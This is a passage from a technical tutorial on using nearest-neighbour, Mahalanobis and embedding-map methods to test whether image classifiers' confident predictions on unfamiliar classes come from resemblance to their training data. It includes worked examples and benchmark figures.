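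| Encoder | How it learned | THINGS (3,400 pairs) | ImageNet-HSJ (1,390 pairs) | CIFAR-10H (45 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | Pictures and captions | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| DINOv2-small | Pictures alone | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet labels | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Masked autoencoder | Filling in hidden parts of pictures | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
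| Untrained ResNet-50 | No training | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Raw pixels | No training | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

No encoder comes first on all three. The masked autoencoder is the worst of the trained encoders on each, which is a reason not to use its distances to measure resemblance. The untrained network reaches 0.53 on CIFAR-10H, so a moderate correlation on those 45 pairs is very weak evidence for an encoder. OpenCLIP's lead on THINGS may come partly from knowledge about objects rather than their appearance, because human judgements mix the two and captions probably do too.

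These figures compare whole classes, and agreement on individual pictures may be lower. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) used an odd-one-out task in which people saw each set of three pictures alongside others. DINOv2 matched people's choices in 53.6% to 65.7% of cases, depending on the method, and a version adjusted to fit human judgements matched 57.7% to 68.7%. Guessing would match a third. People don't always agree with one another, so no encoder could reach 100%.

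What counts as similar also depends on the examples someone has seen. Vera reanalysed an experiment in which 520 adults learned made-up words from pictures. After seeing three Dalmatians with one name, for instance, people rarely gave that name to other kinds of animal, but after seeing three different animals with one name, they usually did. Across all the words, people extended the name this broadly 1.1% of the time in the first case and 77.5% in the second. But the average DINOv2 distance from the examples to the new pictures was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.892 and 0.845.

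It is better to compare an unfamiliar picture's distance from its predicted class with the spread of that class's own pictures than to use a single cut-off for every class. A distance that is large for a class of nearly identical warblers may be ordinary for a class that covers all dogs.

### Preparing the pictures

Both sets should go through the same resizing, cropping and file compression, because all three can change the embeddings. Vera's preparation for DINOv2 resizes the shorter side of a picture to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, which removes an eighth of the width and height of a square picture. Another encoder in the same study received the whole frame. A bird near the edge could therefore be cropped out of only the DINOv2 input, and the embeddings would disagree for a reason unrelated to resemblance.

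Processing two sets of pictures identically cannot remove traces already in them, such as those left by the camera. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each encoder to match each photograph to the other one of the same subject. Some encoders succeeded almost every time when the incorrect candidates came from the same type of camera as the correct match. When they came from the same type of camera as the original photograph, success could drop below 85%. CLIP-type encoders were affected most. In a larger collection, an average of 70.0% of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in one CLIP model came from the same type of camera as the picture, compared with 54.1% in DINOv2.

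*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) traces this sensitivity to training data in which camera settings or compression correlate with the subject of the picture. Bird photographs, for example, tend to have different exposure times from photographs of kitchens. When the researchers deliberately linked compression to class in ImageNet, networks trained on it became more sensitive to compression, and also to resizing and camera make. Blurring pictures, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale during training reduced the sensitivity. DINOv2's training includes these changes, which is a reason to prefer it when the two sets come from different sources.

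For the classifier, the relevant embedding is the input to its last linear layer, because the logits depend on nothing else. Earlier layers hold more information about image quality. Stojnić and colleagues recovered images' compression settings from an ordinary ResNet-50's embeddings best after the third of five blocks, and less well in deeper ones. The final embedding is therefore a sensible default for the independent encoder too, though an earlier layer may keep a fine visual detail that later ones drop.

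The layer that the software returns is worth checking. In Kazanskii and Kasianov's comparison, MobileNet-V2's embedding had 1,000 numbers, the same number as there are ImageNet classes, so these were probably class scores rather than features. This could explain part of the model's poor result.

### What the independent encoder has already seen

An encoder's training data may already include the supposedly new classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models on ImageNet-OOD, whose pictures come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. Among the most accurate vision transformers and ConvNeXts, those first trained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting the new classes, though their accuracy on the known classes was almost the same as that of the others.

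An independent encoder whose training data included fur seals is more likely to represent what distinguishes them from sea lions, so it can reveal a difference that the classifier discarded. But if that data included labels for both animals, the encoder was directly trained to separate them, however alike they look. A large distance then shows that a network can learn the difference, but is weaker evidence of how obvious the difference is.

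Encoders trained without class labels avoid that incentive, but their training data may still include the animals. Outsiders can't check this when the data are private, as they are for many large encoders. For an ImageNet classifier, the older DINO is a useful control because it was trained on the same ImageNet pictures without their labels. If DINO also places an unseen animal far from the known ones, training on a larger collection can't be the reason.

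## How do nearest-neighbour distances test the explanation?

If resemblance explains the confidence, unfamiliar pictures that get confident labels should lie closer to the training data than those that don't. The training pictures nearest to the confidently labelled ones should also mostly belong to the class that the classifier names. Checking either prediction requires a definition of the distance from one picture to a whole training set. A common one comes from the OOD detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022).

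### Measuring the distance to a training set

The detector works in five steps.

1. Run every training picture through the encoder and store the embeddings.
2. Divide each embedding by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. Embed and scale the new picture in the same way, and measure its straight-line distance to every stored embedding.
4. Sort these distances and keep the $k$-th smallest.
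5. Find the distance within which 95% of held-out known pictures fall. A new picture beyond this threshold counts as OOD.

If $z = h/\lVert h\rVert$ is the scaled embedding of the new picture and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored one, the score is

$$r_k = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert$$

Here $k$ is the number of neighbours, not classes. The distance runs from 0, when two embeddings point the same way, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. The threshold depends only on known pictures, so nobody can tune it to make the unfamiliar ones look near or far.

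A short distance means that the training data are dense around the new picture. With $n$ stored embeddings of $m$ features each, the estimated density is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k^{\,m-1}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. (The exponent is $m-1$ because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere.) Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on $r_k$ is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that the input is ID. Their proof assumes that OOD inputs lie evenly across the regions where known inputs are rare. Unseen warblers that cluster around the known warblers break this assumption, so the proof offers little reassurance about near OOD inputs.

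The measured results show a similar limit. On an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the detector had an average FPR@95 of 54.7% over four test sets, compared with 67.0% for softmax confidence. Nearly all the improvement came from textures, where the rate fell from 68.0% to 10.9%. The rate rose from 55.0% to 59.8% on plants and from 74.0% to 78.2% on one of the two sets of scenes. Some scenes were accepted because they contain known objects, but many of the plants lie as close to the training data as known pictures do, at least in the classifier's own embedding.

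### From a detector to a test

We can't judge the explanation by the AUROC of a distance score, because that measures how well distance separates unfamiliar pictures from known ones, while the explanation is about differences *among* unfamiliar pictures. Suppose every unseen bird lies far from the training data, but the ones with confident labels lie less far than the rest. Distance is then an excellent detector, and the pattern still fits the explanation. If all the unseen birds instead lie close to the training data, whatever their confidence, distance is a useless detector and doesn't explain why only some of them get confident labels.

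A more direct test is to split the unfamiliar pictures by confidence and compare the two groups' nearest-neighbour distances. Held-out known pictures are again the baseline, because each training picture would be its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

Splitting at a cut-off such as 0.9 discards information, so a correlation is also useful. Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank and runs from −1 to 1, is suitable because confidence values cluster near 1 and distances have no natural unit. The correlation between distance and confidence should be negative if resemblance explains the confident predictions and positive if extrapolation does, provided in the second case that the distances come from embeddings that keep their original length.

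The neighbours' labels add a more specific check. If an unseen bird gets the label "cardinal" because it resembles cardinals, cardinals should be over-represented among its nearest training pictures. With 100 equally common species, one neighbour in 100 would have the predicted label by chance.

Photographs of the same unseen species are not independent. If a species happens to look like a cardinal, fifty photographs of it are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty, so any significance test should shuffle or resample whole species. Some classes are also more spread out than others, and one can adjust for this by dividing each distance by the typical distance for held-out photographs of the predicted class.

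### A worked example with six birds

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier is trained on 100 bird species, and six photographs show birds of six other species. An independent encoder supplies the embeddings, and $k$ is 5. Of 20 held-out photographs of species from the training set, 19 have a distance of 0.62 or less, so the threshold is 0.62.

| Unseen bird | Confidence | Distance to 5th neighbour | Within the threshold? | Neighbours with the predicted label (of 5) |
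|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.38 | yes | 4 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.45 | yes | 5 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.71 | no | 0 |
| D | 0.71 | 0.52 | yes | 2 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.66 | no | 1 |
| F | 0.42 | 0.80 | no | 1 |

Two of the three birds with confident predictions (A, B and C) fall within the threshold, compared with one of the three with unconfident predictions. The median distance is 0.45 for the first group and 0.66 for the second.

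For the rank correlation, we rank the birds from most to least confident, which gives 1 to 6 in the order of the table. Ranking them from closest to farthest gives 1, 2, 5, 3, 4 and 6. The differences between the two rankings are 0, 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 6. With $n$ birds and differences $d_i$, the correlation between closeness and confidence is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{36}{210} = 0.83$$

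so the correlation between *distance* and confidence is −0.83. Of the 720 possible orderings of six birds, 21 would give a correlation at least this negative, or about 3%.

A and B fit the explanation well because they lie as close to the training data as ordinary photographs of known species do, and nine of their ten neighbours carry the predicted label. C doesn't fit, because it is farther from the training data than nearly all the held-out birds and none of its neighbours belongs to the species the classifier named. The classifier's confidence on C could come from the background, from one strong familiar feature in an otherwise strange bird, or from extrapolation. D is close to the training data but doesn't get a confident label. If its other three neighbours all belong to one other species, D probably resembles two known species, and the evidence for each lowers the probability of the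 other.

Resemblance is a good explanation for two of the three confident errors, but something else produced the third. With so few birds, just one more like C, with a confidence of 0.95 and a distance of 0.75, would weaken the correlation from −0.83 to −0.68.

### How many neighbours?

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These values are 1%, 40% and roughly 100% of the training pictures in a single class, which vary too much to give a general rule for choosing $k$. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) measured distances between pieces of program code and got the best results with a single neighbour. Their average AUROC for recognising unfamiliar code fell from 0.739 with one neighbour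 to 0.598 with 100.

The distance to the nearest neighbour is short if even one training picture resembles the new one, while the distance to the thousandth is short only if a thousand do. A few similar training pictures may be enough to teach a classifier a feature, which is a reason to prefer a small $k$ when testing resemblance. The label check also needs a small $k$. If a species has 30 training photographs and $k$ is 50, at least 20 of the neighbours must belong to other species, however strong the resemblance. It is safest to fix several values of $k$ in advance and report the correlation for each.

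The best $k$ also depends on the size of the training set. In the density formula, $k$ and $n$ appear only as the ratio $k/n$, so keeping one picture in 100 and dividing $k$ by 100 should leave the distances roughly unchanged. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that using a random 1% of the training pictures lowered the best $k$ from 1,000 to 10, as the formula suggests. The FPR@95 of a network trained to pull pictures of the same class together barely changed, from 38.5% to 39.2%. If $k$ stays fixed while the set grows, every distance shrinks. A species with 200 training photographs will then seem closer to an unseen bird than an equally similar species with 20, unless the comparison uses the same number of photographs from each.

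### Misleading neighbours

Photographers often take several pictures of the same bird within a few seconds. If some go into the training set and others into the held-out set, the held-out birds will have tiny distances, the threshold will be too strict, and the unseen birds will look farther away than they should. An unfamiliar picture can also look closer than it should if it shares a watermark or most of its background with a training picture. Ievtushenko and colleagues used a hash (a short code computed from the text) to remove duplicates before dividing their data. This catches only exact copies, so near-copies need a separate search, for example among the pairs with the shortest distances.

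Some training pictures are near neighbours of implausibly many other pictures. These "hubs" appear in embeddings with many features because a point near the centre of the data is slightly closer to everything than a typical point is. They are easy to find by counting how often each training picture appears as a neighbour. If 1,000 unfamiliar pictures each have ten neighbours from a training set of 10,000, each training picture appears once on average, and one that appears 200 times is a hub. An unseen bird whose neighbours are mostly hubs may not resemble any of them in particular. Recalculating the distances without the hubs shows how much the result depends on them.

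Unusual training pictures can distort distances too. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined one feature of a ResNet-50 and separated training pictures with typical values from those with extreme ones. The typical values were closer to those of new pictures from known classes than to those of unfamiliar pictures, but the extreme values were closer to those of unfamiliar plants. Liu and colleagues propose pulling extreme values back to a limit set by the bulk of the training data, which lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR@95 on the plants by 5.65 percentage points. In a test of resemblance, the same adjustment could show whether a few unusual training pictures produce the apparent closeness.

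Distances also become more similar as the number of features grows. In three dimensions, the distance between two random unit vectors is between 0.32 and 1.97 in 95% of cases. In 512 dimensions, that range narrows to between 1.35 and 1.47. The density formula implies the same effect, since doubling the density with 512 features shortens $r_k$ by only 0.14%. Real embeddings vary mainly in far fewer directions, so the effect is milder, but a gap of 0.02 between two groups of birds may still matter. We can judge whether it does only by comparing it with the spread of the held-out birds' distances.

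### Why unit length can hide a distant input

The detector works much better when every embedding is scaled to length 1. Without scaling, the same network of Sun and colleagues that had an FPR@95 of 38.5% would accept about 99% of unfamiliar pictures. They explain that known pictures have longer embeddings in this network, which puts them far apart. Suppose two known birds have embeddings of length 10 that point 60° apart. The distance between them is 10. An unfamiliar bird whose embedding has length 5 and points 60° away from one of them is only 8.7 from it, so it looks more familiar than the other known bird.

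But scaling also removes the evidence of extrapolation. Suppose the classifier's embedding is (3, 4) for a known bird and (30, 40) for an extreme input. The distance between them is 45 before scaling and zero afterwards, because both become (0.6, 0.8). If the last layer has no offsets, the extreme input's logits are ten times as large, which in a two-class problem can raise a confidence of 0.88 to more than 0.999999. Someone who looked only at scaled distances would conclude that the input was confidently classified because it closely resembled a known bird.

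In the earlier comparison between encoders, an extrapolated input could therefore look close in the classifier's scaled embedding and far in the independent one, as expected of feature collapse. Reporting the unscaled distance and the length of the classifier's embedding alongside the scaled distance helps distinguish extrapolation from feature collapse. For bird C, an unusually long embedding would point towards extrapolation, though ordinary photographs rarely produce one.

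Lang and colleagues' tests on birds and insects also support reporting distances both with and without scaling the embeddings. Without scaling, nearest-neighbour distance was worse at detecting species one hop from the training data but better at detecting plants and fungi, which are seven hops away.

### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance treats every direction in the embedding alike. The Mahalanobis distance counts a difference for less if known pictures already vary a lot in that direction. For an embedding $h$, the squared distance to the nearest class is

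$$M(h) = \min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary and move together within classes. Suppose two features vary independently, "red plumage" with a standard deviation of 2 and "wing bars" with a standard deviation of 0.5. A bird that differs from the class average by 2 in redness is one standard deviation away, which adds 1 to the squared distance. The same difference in wing bars is four standard deviations and adds 16.

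The Mahalanobis distance normally uses one covariance matrix for all classes, so a feature has the same importance for every class, whereas the highest logit weights features separately for each class. The familiarity hypothesis therefore predicted that the highest logit would detect new classes better, and it did so on all five tests in the 2022 paper that introduced the hypothesis. With six CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes, the AUROC was 0.883 for the highest logit and 0.597 for the Mahalanobis distance. On the hard ImageNet classes, the values were 0.732 and 0.515, respectively.

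Four years later, results on Rozumnyi and colleagues' mislabelled ImageNet photographs seem to show the opposite. On six of their eight networks, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance has the lowest FPR@95 of 21 detectors. "Mahalanobis++" scales the embeddings to unit length before fitting the averages and the covariance, and the "relative" version also subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training data. The table gives FPR@95 in percent, and lower is better.

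| Network | Highest logit | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 82.3 | 80.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 73.6 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 73.1 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 70.7 | 69.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 71.5 | 78.6 | 75.6 | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.4 | 83.5 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| DINOv2-g | 72.1 | 76.0 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 69.5 |
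| EVA02-L | 67.8 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 71.6 | 84.0 | 93.0 | 74.8 | 64.4 |

Scaling accounts for part of the change. The plain Mahalanobis distance, the version from 2022, still performs worse than the highest logit on five of the eight networks. The relative, scaled version outperforms the highest logit on seven, though only by 2.6 to 7.2 points.

The networks' training probably accounts for more. By AUROC, the measure used in 2022, the plain Mahalanobis distance beats the highest logit on SwinV2-B, ViT-B/16, EVA02-L and the two ConvNeXts, the only five networks whose training included labels from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. Training on these labels rewards features that the known classes don't need, and a distance that uses every feature can benefit from them. On ResNet-50, the only network trained solely on the 1,000 known classes, the highest logit does better,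 with an AUROC of 0.718 compared with 0.615 for the Mahalanobis distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) reports a similar weakness in small networks. On ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance has an average AUROC of 0.685, below both softmax confidence (0.793) and nearest neighbours (0.829).

One result from 2022 counts against this account. Training on 80 additional CIFAR-100 classes raised the AUROC of the highest logit from 0.757 to 0.886, but the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.588. Eighty classes may have been too few, or the small network may have lacked the capacity to use them. The eight newer networks also differ in size and design, so the match with ImageNet-21K could be a coincidence.

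The choice of test pictures also affects the results, because objects that people mistook for known classes probably have the features that produce a high logit. A score that also uses features irrelevant to the predicted class has more information for distinguishing these objects from known classes. But this can't be the full explanation, because nearest-neighbour distance also uses all the features and has a higher FPR@95 than the highest logit on every network.

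Which of the two distances does better also depends on the test. On a vision transformer with the same design as ViT-B/16, Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbours did better than Mahalanobis on all four of their test sets, for instance by 7.3% to 17.6% on plants. On the mislabelled photographs, Mahalanobis did better, by 69.2% to 83.5%. If a study of resemblance reports only one kind of distance, its conclusion could be due to that choice.

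### Does distance predict mistakes?

Philipsen and Moeslund (2020), in *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, plotted a network's errors against the distance from each new input to the nearest training example. The network compressed and reconstructed three-dimensional scans for a slaughterhouse robot, and its errors rose with distance. These were reconstruction errors rather than wrong class labels, but most later work looks for the same pattern. If resemblance to the training data explains confident mistakes on new classes, those mistakes should instead become more common as distance falls.

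In Lang and colleagues' test, the unseen birds one hop away were hard to separate from known birds by distance. With combinations of five networks, the distance to the single nearest neighbour gave an AUROC of 0.641 for birds and 0.726 for insects, compared with 0.701 and 0.780 for the highest logit. An unseen bird from a familiar genus was therefore closer to the training data than a known bird in about 36% of random pairs. The explanation requires this closeness, but it was measured in the classifiers' own embeddings, and these figures don't show whether the unseen birds with confident labels were the closest ones.

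Distance is a much poorer guide in some other fields. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 17 methods on networks that predict properties of crystals, such as refractive index. Fifteen were ordinary detectors, and two were probes trained on labels showing which materials were unfamiliar. The best ordinary detector used cosine similarity to the nearest training material and had an average AUROC of 0.531 across 264 combinations of task, network and type of unfamiliar material.

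The detectors did better where the network performed worse on unfamiliar materials than on known ones. In the 153 combinations where this happened, the size of the gap in error explained 45% of the variation in the cosine detector's AUROC. Across all 264 combinations, it explained 27%. In the line fitted to the 153 combinations, an error twice as large on unfamiliar materials goes with an AUROC about 0.18 higher. These networks output a number rather than a class, so the study has no confidence scores to compare.

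The probes help explain the failures. On two of the five tasks, a linear probe averaged an AUROC of about 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the detectors, so the embeddings contained some differences that the detectors missed. On the other three, the probe did no better than chance, even where the familiar and unfamiliar materials differed substantially in chemical composition. Yu and colleagues conclude that those networks had discarded the difference.

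Ievtushenko and colleagues' study of program code comes closer to the test described above because it includes both confidence and neighbours' labels. They trained CodeBERT, a language model for code, to distinguish functions with a security flaw from repaired versions of the same functions. The test set had 845 such pairs. Some were similar to the training data, while others had unfamiliar kinds of repair or came from unfamiliar projects or a later year. They sorted the 1,690 functions into ten equal bins by distance to the nearest training function.

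Accuracy fell from 83.4% in the closest bin to 47.9% in the farthest, which is no better than chance. But about half of that drop had happened by the second and third bins, where accuracy averaged about 66%. Distance only weakly predicted errors on individual functions, with a rank correlation of 0.157. Code from the later year was the farthest group, with an average distance of 0.705, but its accuracy of 57.4% was higher than the 51.7% for code from unfamiliar projects, which was closer at about 0.65.

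To see how confidence changed with distance, Ievtushenko and colleagues used a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and measured distances with an independent encoder, the original CodeBERT before any training on the task. From the closest bin to the farthest, Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.9%, but its mean confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78. Closeness to the training data therefore explains very little of the confidence here. The result may not apply to new classes, since every function in this test belonged to one of the two classes the model could choose. All the functions were also C or C++ code, so even the farthest ones probably shared many features with the training data.

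The neighbours' labels fit the explanation better. For repaired functions that the trained CodeBERT wrongly flagged as flawed, an average of 51.1% of the ten nearest training functions were flawed, compared with 46.0% for repaired functions it labelled correctly. When Ievtushenko and colleagues ranked the repaired functions by how much closer they lay to flawed code than to repaired code, the share wrongly flagged rose from 9.4% in the lowest tenth to 58.8% in the highest. However, these distances come from the classifier's own embedding, and its training pulled functions with the same label together, so some link between the neighbours' labels and the predicted label was almost guaranteed. Repeating the count with the original CodeBERT would show how much of the link remains without that training.

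## What can a two-dimensional map of both sets show, and where does it mislead?

A nearest-neighbour distance gives one number per picture, so it can't show whether fifty confidently labelled birds all lie near the same known species or are scattered among twenty. Researchers often look for such patterns by plotting the embeddings in two dimensions. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so any such map loses a lot of information about distance. The three common methods, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, lose it in different ways.

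### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are these directions (as vectors of length 1) and $\mu$ is the average embedding, a picture with embedding $h$ goes to the point

$$y = \bigl(u_1\cdot(h-\mu),\; u_2\cdot(h-\mu)\bigr)$$

The formula works for any picture, including one that played no part in choosing the directions.

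A two-dimensional PCA map drops all but two directions of the embedding, which can shorten the distances between points but never lengthen them. Suppose a known cardinal and an unseen bird differ by 3, 4 and 12 along three perpendicular directions. The full distance is 13, but a map of the first two directions puts the birds only 5 apart. Two points that are far apart on the map are therefore at least that far apart in the embedding, but two points that overlap on the map may not be close in the embedding. Li and colleagues' PCA plot showed dogs overlapping cats. That would have been weak evidence without the Mahalanobis distance, which uses every direction and also failed to separate the dogs from the cats.

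### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) has no such formula. It starts with the points in some arrangement and moves them around until neighbours in the embedding are also neighbours on the page. For each picture $i$, it first turns the distances to all the other pictures into shares that add up to one:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

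The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the shares fall with distance. Users set it indirectly by choosing a *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours each picture should have. The algorithm then adjusts $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of the shares (in bits) equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. For a bird with only three others around it, the shares would be as follows.

| Distance to the other bird | Share when $\sigma_i = 1$ | Share when $\sigma_i = 2$ |
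|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.8 |

With $n$ pictures, t-SNE combines the shares in the two directions into $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$. It calculates a similar quantity $q_{ij}$ from the positions on the page, proportional to $1/(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$, and moves the points to reduce the loss

$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

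The loss is high when the map places close neighbours in the embedding far apart, but it rises much less when the map places two distant pictures side by side. The map therefore tends to keep close neighbours together, but the width of the gap between two clusters means little.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) works similarly to t-SNE, but uses a number of neighbours instead of a perplexity. Its loss also has a separate term that penalises placing pairs close together on the map when they are not neighbours in the embedding. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) describes UMAP as better balanced between local and global structure, though neither method preserves exact distances.

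UMAP may also split a continuous region. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) reports a suspected case in a network that decodes radio signals. Clustering the network's activations after UMAP gave 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Clustering them without UMAP gave 139 that were easier to interpret, though it left more samples outside any cluster.

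### Both sets need the same map

Rotating or shifting a whole t-SNE map leaves the loss unchanged, and runs from different starting positions can produce different arrangements. So if someone fits separate maps to the known and unseen birds, clusters in the top left corner of both may have nothing in common.

Fitting a separate PCA map to each set causes a similar problem. Suppose the known birds' embeddings are centred on (0, 0) and the unseen birds' on (50, 50). PCA subtracts each group's own average, so both groups are centred on (0, 0) in their maps. If the maps were overlaid, the groups would appear to overlap almost completely, even though their centres are about 70 units apart in the original embeddings.

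One solution is to fit a single map to all the pictures. Another is to fit it to the training pictures and then add the unfamiliar ones. PCA makes the second approach easy, but it then takes its directions from the known birds alone, so the map may not show a feature that varies only among the unseen birds. UMAP can also add points to a finished map. *InfoCIR* (2026) describes an image-search tool that uses UMAP to add new search prompts in real time, whereas standard t-SNE would typically have to run again. But a fixed UMAP map places an unseen bird using only known birds as neighbours, so the unseen bird is likely to land near some of them whatever it looks like.

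In a joint map, photographs of unseen birds can be neighbours of one another, so the result depends on how many there are. A perplexity of 50 gives each photograph roughly 50 neighbours. If an unseen species has only ten photographs, the remaining neighbours must come from other species, however different they look.

The choice of sample can change the whole map. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes UMAP maps of a language model's internal states. Many maps fitted to 100,000 points had no outliers, but with 500,000 points, a few extreme outliers nearly always squeezed everything else into a small cluster. Outliers from two different texts landed almost on top of each other, although their original vectors were not similar.

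### New classes near the centre

The paper that introduced the familiarity hypothesis collects three maps of known and new classes, one made with each method.

| Method | Known pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | The 10 CIFAR-10 classes | The 100 CIFAR-100 classes |
| PCA | Faces of celebrities | ImageNet photographs |
| UMAP | Six CIFAR-10 classes | The other four CIFAR-10 classes |

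The t-SNE map comes from *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), in which networks learn to detect novelty by contrasting pictures with one another and with altered copies of themselves. In these maps, the new classes gather near the centre. This is clearest in the UMAP map, where six clusters of known pictures surround a middle that contains mostly new ones. The paper links this pattern to the smaller feature norms of new classes. A picture that activates few familiar features has an embedding near zero, so it stays in the middle while training pulls the known classes outwards.

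The maps are weaker evidence for this than the norms, because the centre of a map is not the zero point of the embedding. t-SNE and UMAP normally use only the distances between pictures, so adding the same vector to every embedding would leave the map unchanged. PCA puts the average embedding at the centre. A new picture can land there because its features are weak, because it shares features with several known classes, or because it is far from the average in a direction the map leaves out.

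The colours in these maps also distinguish only known from new classes. If the hypothesis is right, the new pictures in the middle should mostly have unconfident labels, and the confident errors should be the few new pictures inside the clusters. Checking this requires the classifier's confidence for each point, which the maps don't show.

Genç and colleagues map near and far OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 networks trained in four ways. The far inputs tend to lie apart from the dense clusters of known inputs, and the near inputs tend to lie closer to them, as we would expect if near inputs resemble the training data more. With ordinary training, the detection AUROC was 0.882 for near inputs and 0.910 for far ones, a smaller difference than the maps suggest. Genç and colleagues use the maps only as illustrations and calculate every detection score from the networks' original outputs or features.

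### Why a distant picture can land beside a known one

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that t-SNE discards the distances that a test of resemblance needs. Adding the same amount to every squared distance does not change the shares t-SNE computes from them. The bird in the earlier table has squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 to its neighbours. If we add 100 to each, the distances grow from 1, 2 and 3 to 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, so the three neighbours are almost equally far away. But the shares are still 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, because the extra 100 multiplies the top and bottom of each share by the same factor, which cancels.

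A t-SNE map with perfectly clean clusters could come from data whose clusters are barely separated. Bergam and colleagues demonstrate this with measurements of 2,638 cells. They built an "impostor" dataset in which every cell has the same neighbours in the same order as in the original data, but all the distances are nearly equal. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets are almost impossible to tell apart.

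The same cancellation can hide how far an unfamiliar picture is from all the others. Suppose we add 100 only to the squared distances between one unseen bird and all the known birds. The known birds' shares for the unseen bird fall to almost zero, but its own shares don't change and still add up to one. Because t-SNE averages the shares in both directions, the unseen bird keeps about half the total attraction of an average point, however far away it is.

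Bergam and colleagues prove that this limits how isolated any single point can look. On a finished map of a large dataset, the gap between one point and all the others is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map, and in their experiments it was rarely more than 0.2 times that width. They also mapped a sample of 5,050 financial records, including 50 fraudulent ones that lay outside the bulk of the data. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the others. In further tests, t-SNE often put outliers at the edges of clusters, and UMAP tended to put them deep inside.

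In the six-bird example, C got a confident label despite lying far from the training data. A t-SNE map could easily place C at the edge of a known cluster, where it would appear to resemble the training data as A and B do.

A single point can also hide clusters in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues generated two groups of points, 400 points in total with 2,000 features per point, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others. It became the nearest neighbour of most of them, and the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but not from the PCA map. The added point is an extreme hub, which is a good reason to search for hubs before drawing a map.

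### Jumps and fragments

When an embedding changes slightly, its position on a PCA map changes slightly too. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2025) shows that t-SNE and UMAP have no such continuous function from embeddings to positions. They position only the pictures they were fitted to, and each position depends on all the others.

To find out what happens between those pictures, Liu and colleagues add one new picture with embedding $x$, freeze every existing point, and look for the position $y$ that gives the lowest loss:

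$$f(x) = \arg\min_y L(y;x)$$

They call $f$ the *leave-one-out map*, or LOO-map. It relies on the assumption that adding one picture hardly moves the others. In a test with 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the existing positions changed by about 4% of the map's overall size. The second run started from the first run's positions, so the test shows that one arrangement is stable, but not that runs from different starting positions agree. The assumption can fail when one point is a neighbour of nearly all the others, as Bergam and colleagues' added point shows.

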